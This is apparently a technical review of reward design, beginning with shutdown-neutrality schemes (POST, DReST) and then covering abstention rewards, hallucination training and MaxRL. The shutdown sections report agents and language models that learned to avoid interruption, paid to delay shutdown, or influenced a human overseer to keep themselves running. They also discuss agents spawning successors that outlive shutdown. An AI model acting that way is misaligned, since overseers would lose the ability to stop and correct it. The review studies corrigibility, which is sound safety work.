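Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that the agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the compensation. They suggest multiplying V(R′) by slightly less than 1, which should make the arrangement more stable. The drawback is that the agent then has a tiny incentive to get the switch pressed. With a factor of 0.99, a press is worth 10.01 in the example.

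When Nate Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem in 2015, they asked for more than indifference. The agent should also tolerate correction, not deceive its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. An indifferent agent may not make these repairs. If the wire to the off switch breaks and fixing it reduces the agent's reward by 0.01, the agent has no reason to fix it, because it expects a reward of 10 whether or not the switch works. Soares and colleagues also found that such an agent acts as if shutdown could not happen, so it has no reason to keep itself in a condition where shutting down is safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this limitation and leave active cooperation with correction to further research.

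Few researchers have tested such schemes on trained agents. In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues tested a related approach, safe interruptibility, in a small grid world. This approach relies on the training algorithm to ignore the effects of interruptions. An agent trained with Rainbow, which learns the value of each action, allowed the interruption, but one trained with A2C, a policy gradient method like those used for language models, learned to avoid it.

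### Preferences only between runs of the same length

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose a different kind of balance, designed for policy gradient training. The agent should prefer better runs to worse ones of the same length, but have no preference between runs of different lengths, where a run lasts from the start until shutdown. They call this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

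In behavioural terms, an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and it lacks a preference if it sometimes picks each. POST therefore requires the agent to choose the length of its run at random. Equal rewards do not ensure this, because luck in sampling can still push the agent towards one length. A tie between the best short run and the best long run is also fragile, because one more coin in the long run would break it.

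Their solution is to make the reward for each length fall as the agent repeats it. The agent plays a series of episodes in the same environment, and in episode *i* it earns

$$\lambda^{\,N - \frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

for collecting a coin of value *c*. N is the number of earlier episodes in the series in which it chose the current length, *k* is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The divisor *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so a perfect short run and a perfect long run both start out worth 1. The term (i − 1)/k does not depend on the agent's choices and stops rewards from shrinking as the series goes on. Thornley and colleagues call this DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories.

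With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that collects every available coin earns the following.

| Episode | Earlier choices | Reward for a long run | Reward for a short run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Long | 0.949 | 1.054 |
| 3 | Long, long | 0.900 | 1.111 |
| 3 | One of each | 1 | 1 |

Always choosing the long run earns 2.85 over three episodes, and tossing a fair coin each time earns 3.00 on average. Strict alternation would earn 3.05, but the agent can't tell the episodes apart or remember earlier ones, so it has to use the same probabilities every time. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of at least two episodes, the best policy chooses every length with equal probability and collects as much as possible within each length.

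### The first grid-world agents

Thornley and colleagues tested the reward in nine small grid worlds. In the main one, an episode lasts four steps, or eight if the agent enters a cell with a button. The grid contains coins worth 1, 2 and 3, and the agent can reach the most valuable one only in the longer episode. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to each coin's value, for 131,072 episodes each.

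They score the agents on two measures. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which is 0 if it always picks the same length and 1 if it picks each of two lengths half the time.

Agents trained with the ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time and collected the 3-coin. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, collecting the 3-coin when they did and the 2-coin otherwise. Both groups came close to full usefulness at about the same speed.

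In practice, designers will rarely know the best possible score for each length, so Thornley and colleagues also tested the method without the divisor *m*. One length offered a coin worth 1, and the other a coin worth anywhere from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 whenever the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. That is a loose standard, since a score of 0.5 allows a split as uneven as 89 to 11, but the agents still used both lengths. This tolerance follows from the formula. At λ = 0.9, a tenfold advantage in reward disappears once the agent has chosen the richer length about 22 more times than the other. At λ = 0.8, about 10 extra choices are enough.

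### Why random choices need not mean random resistance

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses the length of its run at random need not resist shutdown at random, because outside a grid world an agent rarely chooses a length directly. It chooses between gambles, and resisting shutdown usually means giving something up to make a long run more likely.

Suppose an agent that leaves the off switch alone has an equal chance of a short run with a return of 10 and a long run with a return of 20. Blocking the switch raises the chance of a long run to 90% but lowers the return by 2 in either case. Blocking has an expected return of 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 18 = 17, compared with 15 for leaving the switch alone, so an ordinary agent blocks it. A neutral agent treats the chances of each length as fixed and only compares returns between runs of the same length. Blocking gives 8 instead of 10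 in a short run and 18 instead of 20 in a long one, so the neutral agent leaves the switch alone.

Thornley (2025) proves in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that POST and some further conditions lead to this kind of neutrality. The main idea is that an agent wastes reward if it picks lengths at random when the choice doesn't affect its reward, but gives up reward elsewhere to make long runs more likely. It could have made them more likely in the first case without giving up any reward.

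The argument assumes that resistance sets back the agent's goal. Thornley and colleagues expect this in almost every situation, because resisting uses up time, energy or computing power that could have gone into the goal. If resistance had no such drawback, the proof would not rule it out, and if it improved the result for every length, a neutral agent would choose it.

### Tests on neural networks and language models

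The first agents stored their policy in a table, and each learned a single grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. They used PPO and A2C, with five training runs for each combination.

| Training | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
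| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents did worse than the others on the training grids but better on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices keep an agent from fitting the training grids too closely, though they did not test this explanation.

A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, was also trained on written versions of the coin task. On 1,000 new prompts with larger coin values, the model trained with the ordinary reward chose the best long run every time. The DReST model chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run the other 564 times. In a separate test of 100 prompts, a model could earn more by influencing a human overseer so that the model would run for longer. The ordinary model did so in 91% of cases and the DReST model in 47%.

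An updated version of the work, posted on the online forum LessWrong, covers two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training set had 2,048 prompts, each offering a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. The important test used 500 prompts of a type the models had not seen in training. As in the off-switch example above, giving something up to delay shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for each run length.

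| Model | Average probability of paying to delay shutdown, before and after training | Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% → 29.7% | 59.4% → 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8% → 22.7% | 53.0% → 0.0% |

This is the best evidence so far that random choice in training carries over to refusing costly delays, since the training prompts contained no gambles. If training had only made the models more random, Llama's 41.8% would have risen towards 50%, but it fell. The effect is partial, because a model that samples its answers would still pay for a delay in about a quarter of cases. The results also do not separate the effect of DReST from that of further training in general, because they compare the trained models only with the models before any extra training.

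In control prompts where delaying shutdown improved the score for every length, Qwen tended to delay it, as the theory predicts. Llama still tended not to, so it may have learned something closer to "do not touch the shutdown time".

### Objections to the same-length proposal

One objection is that no reward could represent the preferences that POST describes. An agent might prefer a long run with two coins to a long run with one, but have no preference between either of them and a short run with one coin. If having no preference meant a tie, the two long runs would both tie with the short run, and so with each other. But the agent prefers one long run to the other, so its preferences must have gaps, where it neither ranks two options nor treats them as equal. Bowling and colleagues' theorem excludes such gaps because it requires a complete ranking. DReST avoids this problem by rewarding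 a whole series of episodes. The return from a series ranks every policy, and the gaps appear only in the agent's choices within one episode.

Gaps may also let an agent trade itself into a worse position. It could swap a long run with two coins for a short run with one, and then swap that for a long run with one coin. Thornley and colleagues reply that people often have incomplete preferences too, and that economists and philosophers have worked out rules for making sequences of choices with them. A rule against accepting anything worse than an option already given up would block the second swap.

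Thorstad objects that a neutral agent can perform worse than an ordinary one. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, an ordinary agent collects 100 and a neutral one averages 50.5, yet both score 1 for usefulness. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay, whether or not he goes to jail. The dodger ignores how his choice affects the chance of jail, just as the agent ignores how its choice affects the length of its run.

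Thornley and colleagues chose their measure because rewarding the total number of coins would teach the agent to prefer long runs. Thornley argues that a neutral agent can still be useful in the ordinary sense, since it behaves like an agent that is certain it can't affect how long it runs. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this. The loss of usefulness is likely to be small where operators decide when a job ends, but large where the agent should decide for itself to keep working.

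The biggest uncertainty is whether neutrality would hold in much more capable agents. Neutrality is meant as a backstop for agents that have learned bad goals, so it is of little use if it is as hard to instil as good goals. Thornley replies that the length of a run is easy to observe and the condition is simple, so designers can reward neutrality accurately and agents should generalise it well. Cullen and colleagues list this as a hypothesis for future work, and they tested agents only in grid worlds and on multiple-choice prompts.

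Neutrality also doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents that carry on after its shutdown. In one reply in the LessWrong discussion, the team concedes this but argues that exact copies would be neutral too. The team also argues that a neutral agent would not give up anything to hide what it was doing, so people would have a good chance of noticing.

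## How the sizes of rewards set the risk an agent will take

When a reward function has three levels, some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worth exactly as much as the middle outcome, even if the designer never intended this. The sizes of the rewards determine the chance of success at which the agent is indifferent between the two. The agent does better to gamble if the chance is higher, and to take the middle outcome for certain if it is lower.

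### The break-even chance

Call the low, middle and high rewards L, M and H. The agent can have M for certain, or it can try for H and get L if it fails. If the attempt succeeds with probability q, the agent should gamble when

$$qH + (1-q)L > M, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \frac{M-L}{H-L}.$$

The fraction on the right is the break-even chance. Adding a constant to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves it unchanged. Raising H alone lowers it.

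In the software task, a failed program earns 0 and a passable one earns 1, so the break-even chance is 1/H.

| Reward for excellent work | Break-even chance | Failures that one excellent program makes up for |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 25% | 3 |
| 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 1% | 99 |

A designer can also start from the risk and work back to the reward. If the agent should gamble only when its chance of success is above q\*, the formula gives

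$$H = L + \frac{M-L}{q^*}.$$

With L = 0, M = 1 and q\* = 0.25, H can be at most 4, because a larger H makes gambles with a lower chance of success worthwhile. At H = 10, the agent gambles whenever its chance of success exceeds 10%.

A designer who wants to keep H at 10 can lower the reward for failure instead. With L = −2, the break-even chance is 3/12, or 25% again. Multiplying the rewards 0, 1 and 4 by 3 and then subtracting 2 gives −2, 1 and 10.

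The limit assumes that the agent can be sure of the middle reward. If its safe option works only with probability m, and otherwise earns L, the break-even chance falls to m(M − L)/(H − L). In the software task the cautious design worked 90% of the time, so at H = 4 the agent should gamble when the gamble's chance of success is above 22.5%. A weaker agent whose cautious design works half the time should gamble above 12.5%, because its safe option is worth less. To keep that agent from gambling at chances below 25%, the designer would have to cut H to 2.

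A gamble can also end in the middle outcome. It then has a higher expected reward than the safe choice when the probability of excellence divided by the probability of failure exceeds (M − L)/(H − M), which is 1/3 at H = 4. A clever design that is excellent 5% of the time, passable 85% and a failure 10% has a ratio of 1/2, so it is worth trying. Its expected reward is 1.05, compared with 1 for a design that is certain to be passable.

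A high top reward can change an agent's behaviour even when outcomes are certain. Humphrys, in *3-reward (or more) reward functions*, compares an action that brings a good event on each of the first four steps with one that brings the best event on the fifth. If the good event earns 1, the best event earns H, every other step earns 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, the four good events are worth 3.44 and the best event is worth 0.656H. The agent therefore chooses the second action once H exceeds about 5.2.

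### Answering or abstaining

A language model that can always abstain by replying "I don't know" faces a simple form of the same choice. It earns M for abstaining, H for a correct answer and L for a wrong one. Researchers call a confident false answer a hallucination.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing partly because the usual tests give them no reason to stop. If a correct answer scores 1 and both wrong answers and abstentions score 0, then M equals L and the break-even chance is zero. A guess with a 2% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.02, while abstaining scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

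Some school examinations deal with guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, the break-even chance is

$$\frac{0-(-\lambda)}{1-(-\lambda)} = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one, and 0 for not answering. At λ = 1 it should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and at λ = 9 only when it is more than 90% likely to be. For a question it would answer correctly 80% of the time, answering has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 at λ = 1 and 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 at λ = 9.

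A threshold t requires a penalty of λ = t/(1 − t), so thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% need penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% case, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question. A single model could then do best at every threshold, whereas if the penalty were unstated it would have to guess how cautious to be.

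### Training with three reward levels

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two-level and three-level rewards for training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO. The model was trained on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark and given retrieved documents. The two-level reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The three-level reward gave abstentions 0, and further runs gave them −0.5 or +0.5. The table adds the break-even chance implied by each reward.

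| Reward for abstaining (correct +1, wrong −1) | Break-even chance | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The results change in the direction the formula predicts. As the break-even chance rises, the model abstains more and makes fewer errors, but also gives fewer correct answers. The two-level reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention.

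Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. Their main measure is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which scores correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions exactly as that reward does. If an abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would score 51.6, against 49.2 for the model trained with 0. The right reward for abstaining depends on how harmful an error is, so these measurements don't show that 0 is right in general.

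The advantages within each GRPO group explain the effect of the two-level reward. In a group with one abstention and one wrong answer, the two-level reward causes advantage collapse, so the model learns nothing about abstaining on a question it cannot answer. Under the three-level reward, the abstention has a positive advantage. In a group with abstentions and a correct answer but no wrong answers, the abstentions have a negative advantage, which teaches the model to answer questions it can solve.

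GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so if a group has only two reward levels, the size of the gap between them does not affect the advantages. Changing the abstention reward from −0.5 to +0.5 can therefore affect the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

### When abstaining scores as well as a correct answer

The two-level reward in that experiment gave abstaining the same reward as a wrong answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives it the same reward as a correct one. In its binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), a second model compares the whole answer with documents from the web and awards 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" earns 1 because it contradicts nothing.

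With M = H, the break-even chance is 100%. A model that refuses every question earns the maximum, and only the KL penalty gives it a reason to answer anything. Let x be the probability that it answers a question, x₀ the same probability for the reference model, and q the chance that an answer is right. The expected reward is 1 − x(1 − q). Subtracting the KL penalty on the choice to answer and finding the maximum gives

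$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{x_0}{1-x_0}\; e^{-(1-q)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model answers 99% of the time and β = 0.1. The best policy then answers 97% of the time when q = 0.9, 40% when q = 0.5 and 1% when q = 0.1. It answers half the time when q = 0.54, or when q = 0.77 if β = 0.05. The strength of the KL penalty therefore affects how much risk the model takes, as λ does in the three-level reward, and a developer who changes it for another reason also changes that risk.

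Chen and colleagues used the scheme to train Qwen3-8B and tested it on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of questions, and the trained model abstained on 55.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When told to give its best guess every time, it was right 20.6% of the time, against 20.2% before training, so it had not lost knowledge in training. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it abstained on 27.5% of questions.

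Longer answers showed a similar pattern. In biographies, the average number of factual claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. When the KL coefficient was too low, the model wrote very short answers, which contain few errors because they make few claims. The developers stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, which is a second safeguard against a policy of refusing everything.

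### How a fixed penalty can lead to constant refusal

Under the three-level reward, a model that knows some answers can do better than refusing every question, but training can still lead it to refuse them all. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Abstention rose rapidly in the first steps and accuracy fell. In the run with the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on every question. All responses in each group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

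They trace this "abstention trap" to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these are the most common groups that affect abstention. Normalisation cancels the size of the penalty in these groups, so a milder penalty would not weaken the push towards abstaining.

If the break-even chance is 50%, the model is right to abstain on a question it answers correctly 10% of the time. But its ability was still improving. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else, the same model went from 38.7% correct to 56.3%. A model that has learned to abstain samples few answers, so it has little chance to make that progress.

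In KARL, a method from Gao and colleagues, correct answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1. Abstaining earns −1 if at least one answer in the group is correct and +1 if none is. In the first stage of training, half the questions instead use the plain 1-or-0 reward. Wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0 under that reward, so groups with no correct answers have no effect. In the second stage, all questions use the KARL reward.

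| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 for correct, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| KARL with only the 1-or-0 reward in the first stage | 55.5% | 0.0% | 44.5% |

The last row shows the opposite problem. After a first stage with only the 1-or-0 reward, the model never abstained. The second stage then had no abstentions to reward, and the model did not start abstaining again.

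KARL also changes the break-even chance. If the other seven answers in a group of eight are all attempts, abstaining earns +1 only when all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)⁷. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward when q > (1 − q)⁷, or above about 20%. The break-even chance is about 13% in groups of sixteen, compared with 50% under the fixed reward. Some of the difference between the two trained models in the table therefore comes from how much risk each one takes. If an error loses as many points as a correct answer earns, KARL is slightly ahead, at 26.0 points against 23.4. If an error loses three times as many, KARL is behind, at −7.4 against 0.4.

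Other methods also adapt the abstention reward to the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that use a search engine, first estimates how often the model answers each question correctly. It then sets the reward for refusing to 1 minus that estimate, after applying a scaling factor for confidence, and subtracts a penalty that varies by batch to prevent collapse. Wei and colleagues found that estimates made before training did not improve their three-level reward, probably because the model's knowledge changed during training.

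Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, take the estimate from the current group instead. If a share p̂ of the attempted answers is correct, they add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, which they derive as the best reward for abstaining. This reward exceeds the expected reward from answering, 2p̂ − 1, exactly when p̂ is below 0.5. It therefore has the same 50% threshold that they criticise the fixed reward for applying to all questions. The adjustment strengthens the push towards abstaining below the threshold and towards answering above it. It beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, with one training run per method, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

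### Why the KL penalty may not prevent collapse

The KL penalty ought to hold a model near its reference behaviour, and in Binary RAR it was the main reason to answer at all. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that it can fail at this with the three-level reward. Let the model answer with probability x, controlled by a score v through the logistic function, and let v₀ be the reference model's score. For a question that the model would get right with probability q, the average update to v is proportional to

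$$x(1-x)\,\big[(1+\lambda)q - \lambda - \beta(v - v_0)\big].$$

The first part of the bracket is the expected reward for answering, and the last part is the effect of the KL penalty. The factor x(1 − x) multiplies both, so when the model hardly ever answers and x is close to zero, both have little influence.

This would do little harm if each question had its own score. Suppose λ = 4.5, which puts the break-even chance at 82%, and the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% on the rest. Answering is worth +0.45 on average for an easy question and −3.4 for a hard one. Scores would rise for easy questions and fall for hard ones, and the model would settle close to the correct rule.

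But a language model uses the same parameters for all questions. Answering everything loses 1.475 per question on average, so the early updates lower the score for every question. By the time the model answers one question in a thousand, the shared factor is about 250 times smaller than at x = 0.5, and the model learns very slowly that some questions are worth answering. Its average reward has climbed from well below zero to almost zero, so the training curve looks like steady improvement, even though a model that answered only the easy questions would earn 0.225.

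The proof needs three conditions. Answering everything must lose reward on average, the questions must share a limited set of parameters that control whether the model answers, and abstaining must be an action that the model samples during training. In the cases the proof covers, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse. Che and colleagues add that the direction of the KL penalty matters. The usual penalty averages over the trained model's answers, so it stays finite when the model refuses everything. A penalty that averaged over the reference model's answers would grow without limit as the chance of answering approached zero, so the model would still answer sometimes.

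GRPO's normalisation also changes the rule. Once answers are rare, a group of G usually contains at most one, and the rest are abstentions with a reward of 0. The lone answer has an advantage of √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, or ±2.65 in a group of eight, whatever λ is. Its average advantage is positive when q is above one half, as if the designer had set λ = 1. With λ = 4.5, training would encourage the model to answer questions on which it is right 50% to 82% of the time, although answering them loses reward on average.

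The same arithmetic applies to the limit on H. Suppose a software agent almost always writes passable programs, and only one program in a group of eight uses the ambitious design. Under GRPO, that program's advantage is +2.65 if it is excellent and −2.65 if it fails, whether H is 4 or 100. The agent would therefore learn to gamble more often only if more than half of its gambles succeeded. H begins to matter when gambles are common enough for excellent, passable and failed programs to appear in the same group.

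Che and colleagues tested the collapse on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a training method that subtracts a baseline but does not divide by the standard deviation. The model's first word had to be one of two markers, for answering or refusing, so its probability of answering was easy to measure. They mixed questions it could answer with questions it could not. In all three runs, its median probability of answering 500 held-out questions that it answered well fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer those questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

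A control run supports this explanation: the median stayed at 1.000 when the reward signal was removed from only the hard questions and the KL penalty was kept. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. Collapse is therefore not always permanent, but few developers would continue a run for that long.

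The experiments used a mixture of questions chosen so that answering lost reward on average, and they tested refusals only as a special marker, not in free text. The other results fit the idea that collapse requires an average loss from answering. On Natural Questions, Gao and colleagues' model started with 55.3% wrong answers and 38.7% correct, so answering lost reward at λ = 1. With retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues' Llama model started with 48.8% correct and 43.5% wrong, and it did not collapse. But an average loss is not sufficient for collapse, because their Qwen model without documents started with more wrong answers than correct ones and still answered about a third of the questions after training.

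The proposed fix removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is a version of the Brier score, and its expected value is highest when c equals q, the true chance that the answer is correct. The operator then decides how high c must be for users to see the answer, so the risk threshold is no longer part of the reward.

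The confidence score should be paired with a reward for correct answers. If a model accurately reports its probability q of being correct, its expected confidence score is 1 − q(1 − q), which is 0.79 at q = 0.3 and 1 at q = 0. On a hard question, the model could therefore gain by deliberately answering wrong and reporting zero confidence. Giving the reward for correct answers a weight above 1 removes this incentive. With a weight of 2, the expected total is 1.39 at q = 0.3 and 1 at q = 0.

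In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised the share of questions whose answers passed the confidence threshold from 47% to about 80%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98%. A small added readout supplied the confidence in these runs, so the results do not show that a model would state its confidence accurately in words.

### Letting the user choose the threshold

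A fixed λ gives a model one attitude to risk, but a person asking for film suggestions and a doctor checking a dose need different ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow a target p written in the prompt, aiming for at least a share p of the answers it gives to be correct. Their method, RLEC, comes from ByteDance and starts from the rule above, with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −p/(1 − p) for a wrong answer.

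Wu et al. had earlier used these rewards with GRPO, but the model ignored the target. He et al. found that most groups contained only one or two reward levels, so dividing by the standard deviation removed the penalty's size from the advantages. The penalty was the only part of the reward that depended on p. He et al. therefore subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

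The size of the penalty then matters, and p/(1 − p) has no upper limit. It is 1 at p = 0.5, 9 at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99. A few questions with high targets could dominate the updates. To prevent this, they multiply all three rewards by (1 − p)ᵇ, where b is a number that they choose. The expected reward for answering becomes

$$(1-p)^{b-1}\,(q-p).$$

The factor in front is positive, so the agent still gains by answering exactly when q is above p. The table shows how the scaling changes the rewards for correct and wrong answers.

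| Target p | Correct and wrong, b = 0 | Correct and wrong, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 and −0.11 | 0.9 and −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 and −1 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 and −9 | 0.1 and −0.9 |
| 0.99 | 1 and −99 | 0.01 and −0.99 |

The penalty never exceeds 1 when b = 1, but for any b below 1 it still grows without limit as p approaches 1, though more slowly.

The scaling doesn't change the threshold, but it weakens the training signal. On a question with q = 0.5 and a target of 0.9, answering has an expected reward of −4 at b = 0 and −0.4 at b = 1. In experiments with b fixed at 0, the model soon learned to tell the targets apart, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With b fixed at 1, it behaved almost identically at every target. He et al. therefore raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training.

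They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When they restored the division by the standard deviation, the model became insensitive to the target again, which is good evidence for their diagnosis. When told to answer everything, the model was right on 57.4% of questions, against 58.2% for a model trained only to be correct, so learning to abstain reduced its accuracy only slightly.

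At the highest target, 81% is still short of the 90% the user asked for. The shortfall comes mostly from factual questions. The model met its targets on two sets of mathematics problems, but on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, it fell short by 38 points on average across the targets. It could correctly answer fewer than 5% of those questions, and a reward for caution cannot help much if the model cannot tell which questions it can't answer.

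RLEC treats abstention as an action, a design that Che and colleagues warn against, but it did not collapse. The range of targets may explain this. The target is 0 in a tenth of cases and otherwise spread evenly up to 0.9, so at b = 1 answering everything is better on average than abstaining for a model that is right more than about 40% of the time. At b = 0 the model must be right more than about 58% of the time, which leaves a smaller margin. A developer who trained only on high targets would have less protection against collapse.

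He and colleagues also compared RLEC with a method that trains a model to report its confidence and applies the threshold afterwards, much like the repair above. They scored each answer as 1 − p if correct and −p if wrong, and averaged the scores over all targets. The confidence method scored higher with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214), but RLEC scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236).

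## Giving extra weight to rare, high-reward outcomes

An agent that maximises average reward may pass over excellent results that it could produce. In the software task with H = 10, a plain design that always passes earns 1. An ambitious design that comes out excellent 5% of the time and otherwise fails earns 0.5 on average, so the plain design is better for a single attempt. But if a user can run 16 attempts and keep the best one, the plain design still earns 1, while the ambitious one earns 10 × (1 − 0.95¹⁶) = 5.6 on average.

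Training can also miss an ambitious design even when its average reward is higher. Nearly every group of samples includes mediocre successes, which grow more common with each update, but few groups include the rare successes. Once the agent settles on the mediocre result, it stops making the attempts that could lead to something better. Several recent methods counter this by giving more weight to outcomes the agent reaches less often.

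### Maximising the logarithm of the success rate

Take a right-or-wrong reward, and let p be the chance that the model answers a given prompt correctly. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of p over all prompts. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose maximising the average of log p, a method they call MaxRL. Supervised training already does this when the designer can compute the probability of the right answer directly. The gradient is

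$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p,$$

so a prompt with success rate p gets a weight of 1/p. Raising the rate from 1% to 2% and raising it from 50% to 51% add the same amount to p, but on the logarithmic scale the first is worth 0.69 and the second 0.02.

Dividing by p removes the slow start described in the first section. The average update there was proportional to p(1 − p), so it becomes proportional to 1 − p, which is about twice as large at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.5.

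On a single prompt, maximizing log p has the same goal as maximizing p, because log p rises whenever p does. The logarithm changes the relative influence of different prompts on the model's shared parameters, and how fast the model learns from prompts it rarely solves.

### How the number of samples limits the weight

p is unknown during training, but K of the N sampled answers are known to be correct. MaxRL adds up the update directions of the correct answers and divides by K, whereas the plain policy gradient divides by N. If K is zero, MaxRL makes no update.

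The chance that at least one answer is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When that happens, the correct answers' average direction is ∇p/p, by the same argument as for tied groups. Multiplying the two gives the average update:

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\;\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

The fraction equals 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. This sum has N terms, none greater than 1, so the weight never exceeds N. At p = 0.01 with 16 samples, the weight is 14.9 rather than 1/p = 100, and reaching 90 would take about 230 samples.

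In ordinary training, more samples only reduce the noise, but here they also change what the agent maximises. Tajwar and colleagues show that with N samples, the goal is the sum, over k from 1 to N, of the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, weighted by 1/k. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) keeps this exact match between sample count and goal in a wider family of methods, from ordinary training to the full logarithm.

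In practice, MaxRL also subtracts a baseline. If m is the share of correct answers in the group, each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − m)/m and each wrong one −1. This replaces N with N − 1 in the formula, so the weight at p = 0.01 becomes 14.0. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong still have no effect on the model.

Other methods maximise the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, for a fixed k. Differentiating 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives a weight of k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. The table compares the weights for groups of 16. The GRPO column shows the normalised update averaged over the possible groups. Only the ratios within a column matter, because the step size sets the overall scale.

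| Success rate p | Ordinary | GRPO | Best of 16 | MaxRL | Full logarithm (1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.7 | 13.8 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.0005 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 | below 0.0001 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The best-of-16 weight almost vanishes at p = 0.5, because 16 attempts would already almost certainly include a correct one. The method therefore does little to make single attempts more reliable. GRPO gives nearly solved prompts as much weight as nearly hopeless ones.

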